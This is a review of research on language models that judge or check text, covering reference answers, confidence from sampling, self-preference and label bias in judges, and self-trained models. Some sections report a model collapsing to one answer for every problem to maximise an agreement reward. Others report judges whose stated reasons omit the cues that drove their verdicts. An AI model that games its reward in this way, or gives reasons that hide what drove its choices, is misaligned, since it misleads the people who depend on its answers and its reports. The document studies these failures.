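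Passages from the scientific literature hardly helped (0.58), because eight passages can't show the median of hundreds of devices. On questions that compared materials or asked about trends over time, Opus without a reference was close to chance.

Qwen3-14B also judged these answers, which makes its verdicts a self-check. Without a reference, it accepted 59% of the right answers and 46% of the wrong ones. Its approval therefore raised the chance that an answer was right from 20% to only 25%, while approval by Opus raised it to about 62%. Qwen3-14B also ranked the setup without retrieved material first, although only 4.2% of that setup's answers were right.

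References help most when there is one correct answer. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a small judge model called Kev-4B reached 88.0% accuracy with a reference on JudgeBench, a test of judges. That was within 7 points of Claude Opus. On a test of whether responses follow precise instructions, Kev-4B scored only 28% with a reference, compared with 50% with a checklist.

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) found that a reference summary alone didn't help a judge detect errors in news summaries. The judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faulty and on sound text) was 0.55 with the reference and 0.57 without. A good summary can choose different facts from the reference, so a difference between the two is weak evidence of an error.

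### When the reference contradicts the judge

Even a judge given a reference may not follow it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct references in four question sets with wrong ones and told judges to grade by the reference provided. They kept only replacements that conflicted with the judge's own answer. For each question, the judge graded one response that matched the reference and one that didn't.

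On the SciQ science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge was 98.5% with the original references and 49.8% with references swapped at random for others of the same type. A judge that rejected every response would score 50%. Llama 3.3 70B fell to 36.2%, which means it accepted responses that contradicted the reference more often than ones that matched it. GPT-5 lost less than 3 points on every question set. The ordinary version of Qwen3-30B lost 49 points, but the reasoning version lost only 14.

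The judges understood the task, because their accuracy hardly changed when the wrong reference was the answer they would have given themselves. They failed when the reference conflicted with their own answer. Telling GPT-4o more firmly to follow the reference reduced its accuracy loss on SciQ from 49 points to 34. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66 points with random swaps, but reduced it when the wrong reference was plausible.

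Some of these swapped references are absurd, and a user may want the judge to reject them. Krumdick and colleagues also saw judges overrule references that really were wrong. But a correct reference is most useful when the judge would otherwise be wrong, and in those cases the reference conflicts with the judge's own answer.

In the finance test, however, GPT-4o followed expert references well on questions it had got wrong. One likely reason is that those references included the full working, while a swapped name comes with no support. Judges may also stick less firmly to their own answers in specialized finance than in school science, which would fit Lee and colleagues' finding of smaller losses on facts that change quickly.

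### Asking compared with sampling

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, using SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. They asked four OpenAI models for an answer and a confidence percentage. They also asked each question 100 times at temperature 1 and recorded how often the most common answer appeared. All four models overstated their confidence. For o1-preview, the best of the four, frequency was more accurate than stated confidence, and its most common answers were correct about as often as they appeared.

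The method probably made frequency look somewhat better than it was. The researchers grouped answers by matching their text, so "Hull" and "Hull, England" would count as different answers. This lowers measured agreement, which makes a model seem less overconfident. At least one of four earlier OpenAI responses to each question had been wrong, so the questions were unusually likely to expose overconfidence.

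In other work on ordinary models, agreement also tends to do better than asking the model. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier findings that agreement is often better calibrated than stated confidence and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In the *Nature* study, P(True) had a lower average AUROC than semantic entropy. With GPT-4.1 mini on 50 GPQA questions, Ding found a rank correlation with correctness of 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but the sample is too small to rank the three.

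For reasoning models, asking does better. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open models on 17 sets of questions. Each sample included an answer and a stated confidence, so they could compare both signals on the same output. The average AUROCs were:

| Subject | Stated confidence, 1 sample | Stated confidence, 8 samples | Agreement, 2 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Both, 2 samples |
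|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.706 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Other sciences | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.666 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.633 | 0.713 | 0.749 |

Agreement between eight samples was better than a single stated confidence, but outside mathematics the gain was only 2 to 3 points, and it took eight long chains of reasoning instead of one. When both methods used eight samples, averaging the stated confidences beat agreement, with some exceptions. On law questions, for example, agreement scored 0.668 and averaged confidence 0.594.

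The best use of two samples was to combine the signals. The combined score is

score = ½ × (share of samples that give the most common answer) + ½ × (average confidence stated in those samples)

If two samples give the answer Hull, with confidences of 90% and 80%, the score is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.85 = 0.925. If the second sample gives York instead and the tie is broken in favor of Hull, the score is ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.70.

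Two samples can only agree or disagree, so agreement alone gives most questions tied scores. Stated confidence breaks these ties, which probably explains much of the gain. Combining both signals with two samples outperformed either signal alone with eight. However, these results are for ranking, and Del and colleagues did not measure calibration, where stated confidence often does worst.

An experiment in the same paper suggests why reasoning changes how agreement and stated confidence compare. With an equal token budget, agreement was a much weaker signal when gpt-oss-20b reasoned at length than when it answered briefly, while stated confidence stayed strong. This fits Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes a model's remaining errors more alike. If a model considers and rejects several answers, its stated confidence may also reflect some of that uncertainty. But combining the two signals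 doesn't help if the model repeats a wrong answer and states 98% confidence each time.

### Asking a model to revise its answer

A model that could judge its own answers well should also be able to correct them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models struggled to correct their answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback, and that their accuracy sometimes fell after revision.

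A model that is usually right has more correct answers that revision could make wrong. Suppose it gets 80 of 100 questions right, and revising corrects 20% of its wrong answers but makes 10% of its right ones wrong. It gains 4 correct answers and loses 8, which leaves it with 76.

Revision works better when the model can check the result against something in the prompt. Kumar and colleagues tested this with instructions that a program can verify. The first drafts met 84% of the requirements, and simply telling the model to revise raised this to 87%. Giving it an accurate list of the failed requirements raised it to 90%, while giving it feedback from a judge that had not seen the task lowered it to 70%.

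Reasoning models already do some revising before giving a final answer, so a second request may have less to fix. Challenging the answer afterwards can still change it for bad reasons. *Certainty robustness* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro, a reasoning model, mostly kept its answers when challenged, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was extremely susceptible to being told it was wrong.

P(True) has a similar weakness. In the conversations that *Not One Belief* (2026) studied, it changed mainly when someone contradicted the answer, and barely moved when someone agreed with it or repeated the question. A bare contradiction contains no evidence about the painter, so if a model drops Hull after a user objects, that is a poor reason to think Hull was wrong.

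## What goes wrong when one text generator scores another?

A model that scores text without a reference tends to give high scores to text like its own. In *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) argue that this bias is built into reference-free evaluation, because a reference-free score and a text generator are the same kind of function.

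### Why a score can act as a generator

A text generator has two parts. One is a function, θ, that gives a number to every possible output for a given input, such as the output's probability. The other is a search for an output with a high number. If x is the input and y is an output, the generator and the two kinds of score look like this:

- Generator: choose the y with the highest θ(x, y)
- Score without a reference: M(x, y)
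- Score with a reference: M(x, y, reference)

M(x, y) and θ(x, y) both depend only on the input x and the text y, so anyone could turn the score M into a generator by searching for the text that maximizes it. That text would, by definition, be the best possible output according to M. This doesn't work for a score that uses a reference, because the reference isn't available during generation.

Deutsch and colleagues conclude that someone can raise a reference-free score by searching for high-scoring text, without building a better model. They also conclude that systems resembling the evaluator's underlying model get higher scores. Text that is better than the evaluator's own best output, including text by people, can get a lower score because its improvements count as differences from that output.

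They tested this on three scores. Prism-src rates a translation by its average log-probability under a translation model. COMET-QE is a model trained to predict human ratings of translations. QuestEval rates a summary by generating questions from the summary and from its source, then checking whether each text answers the questions written from the other.

An existing translation model wrote several English translations of each German sentence, and the one with the highest COMET-QE score was kept. The selected translations scored 0.478, 38% above the best system in a 2019 translation competition (0.347). But by scores that use human references, the texts optimized for the three evaluators were often average or worse. On one dataset, the summaries optimized for QuestEval were among the worst. Nobody rated the optimized texts by hand, so this evidence depends on other automatic scores, which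 have their own flaws.

In one of their examples, a German sentence says that a man isn't ill but has a mighty "Kater", which can mean "cat" or "hangover". The human translation correctly uses "hangover" and scores −1.6 on Prism-src. The translation they optimized for Prism-src says "one powerful cat" and scores −0.4. These scores are average log-probabilities per token, so the typical token has a probability of about 0.20 in the correct translation and 0.67 in the wrong one. A model that mistranslates "Kater" gives the wrong translation a high probability both when it translates and when it scores.

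### How much the evaluator's training matters

An evaluator isn't flawed just because it scores some output highest. A program that multiplies two proposed factors of 8,051 also uses only the input and the output, and the output it scores highest is the right answer. The argument therefore shows only that an evaluator can be biased toward its own output. The size of the bias depends on how far the output it scores highest is from the best text.

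How a metric is trained seems to make a large difference. On German-to-English translation, Prism-src scored all but one of the competing systems above the human translations. COMET-QE rated machine output above human text less often. Deutsch and colleagues suspect this is because COMET-QE was trained on human ratings, including some of human translations. Prism-src uses a translation model trained on much the same kind of data as the systems it scores, so it is likely to share their mistakes.

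They also tried to measure how closely an evaluator's scores track resemblance to its own optimized output. They treated that output as the reference and measured how similar other systems' outputs were to it. For translation, this similarity had an average correlation of 0.95 with Prism-src's scores and 0.92 with COMET-QE's. For summaries, the correlation with QuestEval's scores was 0.88.

These correlations are weaker evidence of bias than they seem. If the optimized output is a decent translation, good systems will resemble it because they also translate well. Deutsch and colleagues also discuss an earlier study in which Agrawal and colleagues found no sign that Prism-src ranked systems too high for resembling its own output. Both findings can be true if resemblance affects the scores but rarely changes the ranking.

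The same reasoning applies to self-checks. SelfCheckGPT compares a sentence with the model's other samples, so the best-scoring biography would contain only claims that every sample supports. "She was a painter" would score close to 0, the best possible score, while a true detail that the model rarely produces would look suspect. Optimizing this score would therefore produce vague text. Deutsch and colleagues recommend using reference-free scores to study how models behave, not as a target to maximize.

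### Do judges prefer their own output?

A judge without a reference has only the input and the output to work from. If it scores text partly by how closely it matches what the judge would have written, it should favor its own output, a bias called self-preference.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) provided influential early evidence. The researchers had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small Llama 2 model summarize 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. Each model then chose between its own summary and one by another model or a person, with neither labeled. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results, because swapping the order reversed GPT-4's preference in 25% of pairs, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%.

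For any two models, the probabilities that each would choose its own summary over the other's added up to more than 100%. Suppose GPT-4 chooses its own summary over GPT-3.5's 70% of the time. If GPT-3.5 agreed about which summaries were better, it would choose its own only 30% of the time. If it chooses its own more often than that, a quality difference that both models recognize can't explain all the choices.

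Panickssery and colleagues suggested that models favor their own text because they recognize it. GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, and extra training on 500 articles raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to over 90%. Models that were better at recognizing their own summaries also preferred them more strongly, though the researchers note that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

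### Separating self-preference from uncertainty

A judge may also choose its own bad answer because it can't tell which answer is better. If it guesses, it will choose its own about half the time. Counting each of those choices as self-preference would give a rate of 50%, even though authorship had no effect on the judgments.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this. Suppose a judge has wrongly answered that the painter was born in York, while a competitor correctly answered Hull. Their test has three steps:

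1. The judge compares its own wrong answer with the competitor's right one. Say it chooses York with a probability of 54%.
2. The researchers replace the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, such as Leeds. The judge now chooses the wrong answer with a probability of 34%.
3. They subtract the second figure from the first. The difference, 20 points, is the part that might be due to authorship.

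Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to four earlier experiments, with 16 judges and nine datasets. Evaluator uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, which left 10.4%. About half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. The results for five judges give an idea of the range:

| Judge and task | Chance of choosing its own worse answer | Difference from another model's worse answer |
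|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, exam questions (MMLU) | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics (MATH-500) | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, exam questions (MMLU) | 35.5% | +0.3 points |
| Gemma 2 9B, mathematics (MATH-500) | 40.8% | −1.6 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

The average of 10.4% is a poor guide to any one judge. It combines judges that clearly favor their own answers with judges that favor their own less than equally bad answers from other models. The larger models often had the most remaining bias. Some of these figures come from few examples because a good model makes few errors. The figure for Qwen2.5-72B is based on 20 questions.

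The last row comes from repeating the experiment by Panickssery and colleagues. It seems to reverse their finding, but it covers only cases in which GPT-4's summary was the worse of the two, as judged by another language model, GPT-5. The replacement summary also only had to be worse than the competitor's, so it could have been slightly worse where GPT-4's was much worse, which would lower the difference. This problem is smaller in mathematics, where answers are either right or wrong. Using only replacements with the same wrong answer as the judge's gave results consistent with the main ones.

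A judge may approve its own errors because it wrote them, in which case a different judge of the same ability would do better. It may instead approve them because it can't answer the question. A different judge of the same ability would then probably do no better, and the remedy is a reference answer or a judge that knows more. Either way, the self-check passes the wrong answer, so the cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy.

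### Eight judges rank the same answers

More recent evidence comes from medicine. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, in random order and without names. For each answer, the researchers calculated

rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the judge that wrote the answer

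Rank 1 is best, so a positive number means the judge placed its own answer higher than the other judges did. All eight judges had a positive bias, which averaged +1.22 positions and ranged from +0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to +2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Counting how often a model ranks its own answers above competing ones can misstate its bias. Comparing its rank for each answer with other judges' ranks for the same answer avoids this problem. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing ones, but the other judges also put Opus first overall, so most of those wins reflect agreement with the panel. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers above only 18.8% of competing ones, but its bias was still positive because the other judges ranked those answers even lower.

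The design doesn't fully rule out the uncertainty that Roytburg and colleagues found. A judge that ranks at random gives every answer an average rank of 4.5. Qwen 3.8 27B's answers had an average rank of about 7, so if Qwen ranked at random on 13% of the questions and agreed with the other judges on the rest, it would show the bias of about +0.32 that the researchers measured, even without any self-preference.

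Random ranking can't explain the result for GPT-5.6 Sol. The published averages imply that the other judges gave Sol's answers an average rank of about 4.7, while Sol gave them about 1.7. If Sol had ranked at random on every question, its bias would have been only about +0.2.

A systematic mistake could still explain some of Sol's bias. If Sol wrongly treats a drug as safe in pregnancy, it will make this claim in its own answer and score it as correct when judging. It might also score the same claim as correct in another model's answer. To rule this out, Ansari and colleagues would have needed equally wrong answers from other models, as in Roytburg and colleagues' control. The doctors' review of the answers is incomplete, so Sol could also be right where the other judges are wrong. The study shows clearly that the choice of judge affects the ranking, usually to the benefit of the judge's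 own model, but it doesn't show how much of this happens because that model wrote the answers.

The bias persisted under several changes to the test. It was +1.26 when judges ranked 100 of the questions without any scoring criteria, and between +0.53 and +0.62 for simulated conversations with patients. Switching from rankings to scores made more difference. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 positions higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. A judge that is strict with every answer can still rank its own first, so scores alone would have hidden Terra's bias.

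Deutsch and colleagues' argument also implies that a judge may prefer its own work to better work by people. Recent models could still make this mistake, since their work can be worse than people's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from the group's own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees. If one of these models ranked its own work above an employee's better version, that alone wouldn't show self-preference, because a judge that can't recognize good work could make the same choice. Such a judge might also prefer another model's poor work to the employee's.

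### What a label does to the score

Some self-preference may come from telling the judge who wrote the text. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this with material that no model had written. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences. The same models then scored the sets from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence.

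Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own sets higher average scores. This difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for how good the sets were and how strict each judge was, and left out two judges that gave almost every set the same scores. With those two included, the same analysis showed a self-preference of 0.18 points, but another analysis that let the effect vary between judges found no significant self-preference.

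The researchers then told each judge that a set was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Sets with the first label scored 0.43 points higher on average than the same sets with the second. It made almost no difference who had really chosen them:

| Who chose the set | Average score with the label "your own" | Average score with the label "another" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
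| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Six of the ten judges gave higher scores to sets labeled as their own, and lower scores to sets labeled as another model's, than they gave without labels. Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals scored from 1 to 10. The label "your own" raised the overall score by 0.20 points but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12, so it doesn't raise scores on every criterion.

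In the medical study, by contrast, revealing the authors' names slightly reduced the average bias, from +1.24 to +1.15 positions on the same 200 questions. One possible reason is that a model may not connect a product name with itself, whereas "your own" is unambiguous. Leaving out both kinds of label makes sense, but removing names would have prevented little of the bias in that study.

The chat format can also label an answer as the model's own, which may be why models are more confident in an answer that appears as their own reply.

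### Judges from the same family

Replacing the judge with a related model doesn't necessarily remove the bias. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Every family judged answers from all four families, but no model judged its own output.

The obvious measure of a judge's bias towards its own model family is how much more often it chooses that family's answers than those of other families, but the results mostly reflected the quality of the answers. Qwen had a bias of 16 percentage points by this measure, and Yi had none. Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's were the worst, so even an impartial Qwen judge would have chosen its own family's answers most often.

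Awuni and colleagues compared how different judges treated the same model family's answers. Yi's answers won 49.7% of comparisons when a Yi model was the judge and 42.1% with other judges, a difference of 7.6 points. All four families' answers won more often with a judge from their own family, by between 3.4 points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma, averaging 6.7. Two human annotators also compared some of the answers. Taking their verdicts into account didn't reduce the effect, although they agreed with each other on only two thirds of the items.

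Much of the family effect may come from familiar wording. The typical probability that judges assigned to a token was about twice as high in text from their own family as in other text. When the researchers added this difference to their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61%. They caution that this doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference. The result fits Deutsch and colleagues' argument, since a judge might itself have written text to which it assigns high probability.

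An average bias of 6.7 points can easily change a close ranking. Among the ten best models on a version of AlpacaEval, a public ranking based on a judge's choices, the typical gap between adjacent models was 1.1 points. Adding judges from other families can offset a preference for one family, though models from different families may still share errors.

### Using agreement as a reward

In the cases so far, another model or a person used the model's scores, but the model itself didn't change. Optimization has a stronger effect if developers also use the score to train the model. They can use agreement between samples as the score, because measuring it doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

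In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on test questions without showing them the answers. For each question, the model wrote 64 answers, and the most common one became the label. Answers that matched this label received a reward of 1, and all others received 0. Reinforcement learning then made the rewarded answers more likely, and the process repeated with new samples.

Accuracy improved on most tests, sometimes by a lot:

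| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 26.9% → 46.7% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved almost as much as when it trained with the correct answers as labels. After training, its single answers were also more accurate than a majority vote had been before training, so the labels evidently improved as the model did.

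Zuo and colleagues attribute part of this success to how the rewards work. Suppose the correct answer is 18, and ten samples include 26 twice, 18 once and seven other numbers once each. The most common answer, 26, becomes the label, although it is wrong. The two samples with 26 wrongly earn a reward, and the one with 18 wrongly earns nothing. The other seven are also wrong and correctly earn nothing, so seven of the ten rewards are right. At the start of training on AIME, only 37% of the labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were.

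The 92% figure makes the rewards look better than they are, because every positive reward in the example goes to a wrong answer. Training on this question therefore teaches the model to answer 26. The improvement must come from elsewhere, such as questions where the majority is right.

Some of the improvement may have little to do with mathematical ability. When Zuo and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 problems grouped by difficulty, its accuracy on the easiest group rose from 25.9% to 71.2%. Before training, the model did better on problems of medium difficulty (36.3%) than on the easiest, so difficulty wasn't the main obstacle. Its answers to the easiest problems also shrank from an average of 2,339 tokens, close to the 3,072-token limit, to 624, so it may have learned mainly to finish and state an answer. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) cites studies in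 which even rewards unrelated to correctness improved results, and says researchers have not settled when training without labels works.

### When training on agreement goes wrong

Training on agreement rewards the most common answer whether it is right or wrong. Suppose a model says that the painter was born in York 60% of the time and in Hull, the right answer, 40% of the time. A common form of reinforcement learning changes the probability of an answer according to its advantage:

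advantage = reward for the answer − average reward

If York is the label, the average reward is 0.6, so York has an advantage of 1 − 0.6 = +0.4 and Hull has an advantage of 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. With the correct label, Hull would have an advantage of +0.6 and York −0.4. Training on the York label therefore makes York more likely and Hull less likely. Once the model always says York, every answer earns 1, the average is also 1, and the advantage is 0, so the reward no longer changes the model. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves in general that this kind of reward pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer toward 1, even if that answer is wrong.

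With enough training, a model can also learn to give the same answer to different questions. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in nearly the same way as Zuo and colleagues, but on larger collections of problems. At first, its accuracy on separate test problems rose about as fast as it did with correct labels. When the model was trained on DAPO, a collection of 17,398 mathematics problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed.

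The reward jumped at about the time accuracy fell. The model had started to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this strategy is optimal, because a model that always gives the same answer agrees with itself perfectly and earns the highest possible reward without solving anything.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example of such a failure in Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, after 846 steps of training on science problems. The model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. For a problem about a turning wheel, it derived the correct formula and again answered 0. Both answers earned the full reward because the answer in all the other samples was also 0.

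The two main studies are compatible because they used different amounts of data. Shafayat and colleagues also trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, as Zuo and colleagues had, and accuracy didn't collapse. The model settled on one answer for nearly every problem, and after that the rewards gave it almost nothing more to learn. With thousands of problems, the model keeps encountering new ones on which its samples still disagree. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that this continued pressure makes it easier for the model to learn one answer for everything than to solve each problem.

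This kind of training also makes agreement useless as a self-check. As a model's samples come closer to always agreeing, the agreement rates for right and wrong answers (r and w in the earlier formula) both approach 100%. Once the samples always agree, agreement can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and semantic entropy is 0 for every question, including those the model used to answer inconsistently. This can happen well before the model gives the same answer to everything, because it only has to settle on one answer per question.

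Shafayat and colleagues tested three ways to prevent the collapse. One was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers. Setting aside 1% of the DAPO problems was enough to find a good stopping point, but this method needs reference answers. Another was to train on only the easiest third of the problems. When they chose the problems on which the original model's samples agreed most, which required no correct answers, accuracy didn't collapse even after three passes through the data.

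Another experiment used the original model's majority answers as fixed labels throughout training. The model could no longer earn a higher reward by changing the labels, so training was much more stable, and the results were about as good. But fixed labels preserve the original model's mistakes, so if its majority answer was wrongly York, the model still learns to say York.

Correcting such a label requires information from outside the votes. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes checking answers with external tools before rewarding them, so that a popular wrong answer doesn't gain more votes in every round. This can work for a calculation, which a program can repeat, but checking the painter's birthplace would require a source. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes safeguards that detect when the correct answer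 is disappearing from the votes and intervene before a wrong majority becomes established. It concludes that these safeguards reduce the problem, but that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

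## Can an evaluator explain its score?

A user who sees a poor score for a biography may want to know which part may be wrong, what reason the evaluator gives for doubting it, and whether that reason produced the score. An evaluator can succeed at one of these and fail at another. For example, it might point to a false birthplace and give a sensible reason for doubting it, even though the score came mostly from the length of the text.

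In *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Machine Translation*, Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2023) call an explanation plausible if it convinces its audience that the score is right, and faithful if it accurately describes how the score was produced. They give the example of a German translation of "Things became complicated" that uses the wrong verb ("bekamen" instead of "wurden") and gets a score of 0.8. One possible explanation is that the verb is wrong but readers can still infer the meaning. Another is that the words "Die Dinge" have eight letters. The first is much more plausible, but the evaluator could have been counting letters, and nobody can tell from reading the explanations.

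### What a sampling score shows

SelfCheckGPT's scores are easy to inspect because each one is an average of contradiction probabilities, one for each sample. In the earlier example, where the sentence "She was born in Hull in 1908" scored 0.69, a user can see which of the five samples name other towns and how much each sample added to the score. The five probabilities explain the score faithfully, since nothing else goes into it. A user can also spot a bad comparison, such as a probability of 0.9 for a sample that calls the painter "a native of Hull". But the classifier that produces each probability gives no reason for it.

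The samples show that the model's answers conflict, but not which answer is right. If the main response gives the painter's birthplace as Hull and four samples give it as York, the user sees the same texts and the same score wherever the painter was actually born.

They also don't show why the model's answers vary. The model may have seen too little about the painter in training, or it may be mixing up two painters with the same name. Adding her dates to the question could fix the mix-up but wouldn't supply missing knowledge, so it would help to know which problem the model has.

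The score doesn't even show exactly where the problem is. A score of 0.69 for the sentence about Hull could reflect doubts about the town, the year or both.

### Scoring one fact at a time

Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *FactSelfCheck*, split sentences into facts that each have a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure). Their simplest version works like this:

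1. A language model lists the people, places and other things in the main response, and the types of relation between them.
2. It uses these lists to turn each sentence into facts.
3. It extracts facts from every sample, using the same names and relations so that matching facts look the same.
4. A program scores each fact in the main response by how many samples lack it:

fact score = 1 − (number of samples that contain the fact) / (number of samples)

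Suppose the sentence is "Born in Hull in 1908, she studied under Ernest Holroyd", and there are five samples:

| Fact | Samples that contain it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (painter, born in, Hull) | 4 | 0.2 |
| (painter, year of birth, 1908) | 5 | 0 |
| (painter, studied under, Ernest Holroyd) | 1 | 0.8 |

The sentence scores 0.33 if the program averages the facts' scores and 0.8 if it takes the highest. Either way, the user can see from the table that Holroyd is the first thing to look up. Two other versions of the method ask a language model whether each sample supports the fact, so they don't need an exact match.

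Splitting sentences into facts did little to help find false sentences. On the GPT-3 biographies, the best version of this method had an area under the precision-recall curve of 92.45, compared with 93.60 for SelfCheckGPT's prompting variant with the same model making the comparisons. On a second set with more varied questions, the best version scored 48.52 and SelfCheckGPT scored 46.91. Guessing would score 21.70 on that set.

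The difference was larger for single facts, at 93.41 versus 86.18. This is partly because SelfCheckGPT scores whole sentences, so a correct birthplace and a wrong teacher's name in the same sentence get the same score. GPT-4o labeled the facts for this test by comparing each one with a Wikipedia biography.

Sawczyn and colleagues then tested whether locating errors more precisely helps a model correct them. GPT-4o revised the GPT-3 biographies from its own knowledge, with either no list of errors, a list of suspect sentences or a list of suspect facts. Afterwards, 23% of sentences were factual with no list, 25% with the list of sentences and 31% with the list of facts.

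The paper reports these results as relative increases of 10.6% for sentences and 35.5% for facts. The gains were about 2 and 8 percentage points, and 64% of the sentences were still false after the more successful correction. A model can know that the name Holroyd is suspect without knowing who the real teacher was.

Even the gain of 8 points is uncertain. GPT-4o graded its own corrections, although it had Wikipedia as a reference. The researchers also set the thresholds for suspect facts and sentences to the values that worked best on these same biographies. Some corrections may have made sentences true by making them vaguer.

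### Why a judge's reasons may not explain its verdict

A judge can give reasons in words, but it generates them like any other text. If the prompt asks for the verdict first, the written reasons can't have influenced it, because the model writes them afterwards, as a likely continuation of something like "Answer 2 is better because". If the reasons come first, they can influence the verdict, since the model computes it from all the text so far. But something the reasons don't mention, such as a label on the answer, may have influenced both.

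Researchers often test stated reasoning by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model that follows the hint also mentions it. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, trace this work to Turpin et al. (2023), who found that models often relied on hidden cues without mentioning them in their stated reasoning. They also cite a 2025 Anthropic report, "Reasoning models don't always say what they think", which found that reasoning models seldom mentioned hints that had clearly influenced their answers.

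Users can also miss a model's reasons if they read only its visible answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open reasoning models. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its working but not in its visible answer, and in 11.8% it mentioned the hint in neither. The visible answer therefore left out the hint in about two thirds of the cases.

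Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, ran a similar test on judges. Each judge chose between two responses and gave a short reason. The researchers labeled one response as written in 1950 and the other as written in 2025, then swapped the labels. They used 100 pairs of explanations of factual topics and 100 pairs of creative texts. The shifts below show how much more often a judge chose the first response when it had the newer date, in percentage points:

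| Judge | Shift, factual | Reasons that mention the date | Shift, creative | Reasons that mention the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points on the creative texts, and it never mentioned the date in its reasons. A date can be relevant to a factual answer, since newer information may be better, but a judge that relies on the date should then say so if its reasons are to be faithful. Why a date should matter for a story is less clear, and the judges almost never mentioned it when explaining their choices on the creative texts.

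These judges are old, and they were asked to be brief. The output format also listed the choice before the reason, so the judges probably wrote the reason after choosing. Newer judges that reason first may do better, but the results show that something irrelevant can influence a judge's choice even when its explanation is sensible.

Tapwal and colleagues tested whether judges do better if they have to write down evidence first. In their procedure, a judge takes notes on each summary, with quotations, and must then base its scores on those notes without changing them. In one test, five small open models compared two summaries with false labels for who wrote them, and then saw the true labels. The models changed their verdicts in 76–85% of cases when they judged directly, but in only 5–22% when they took notes first.

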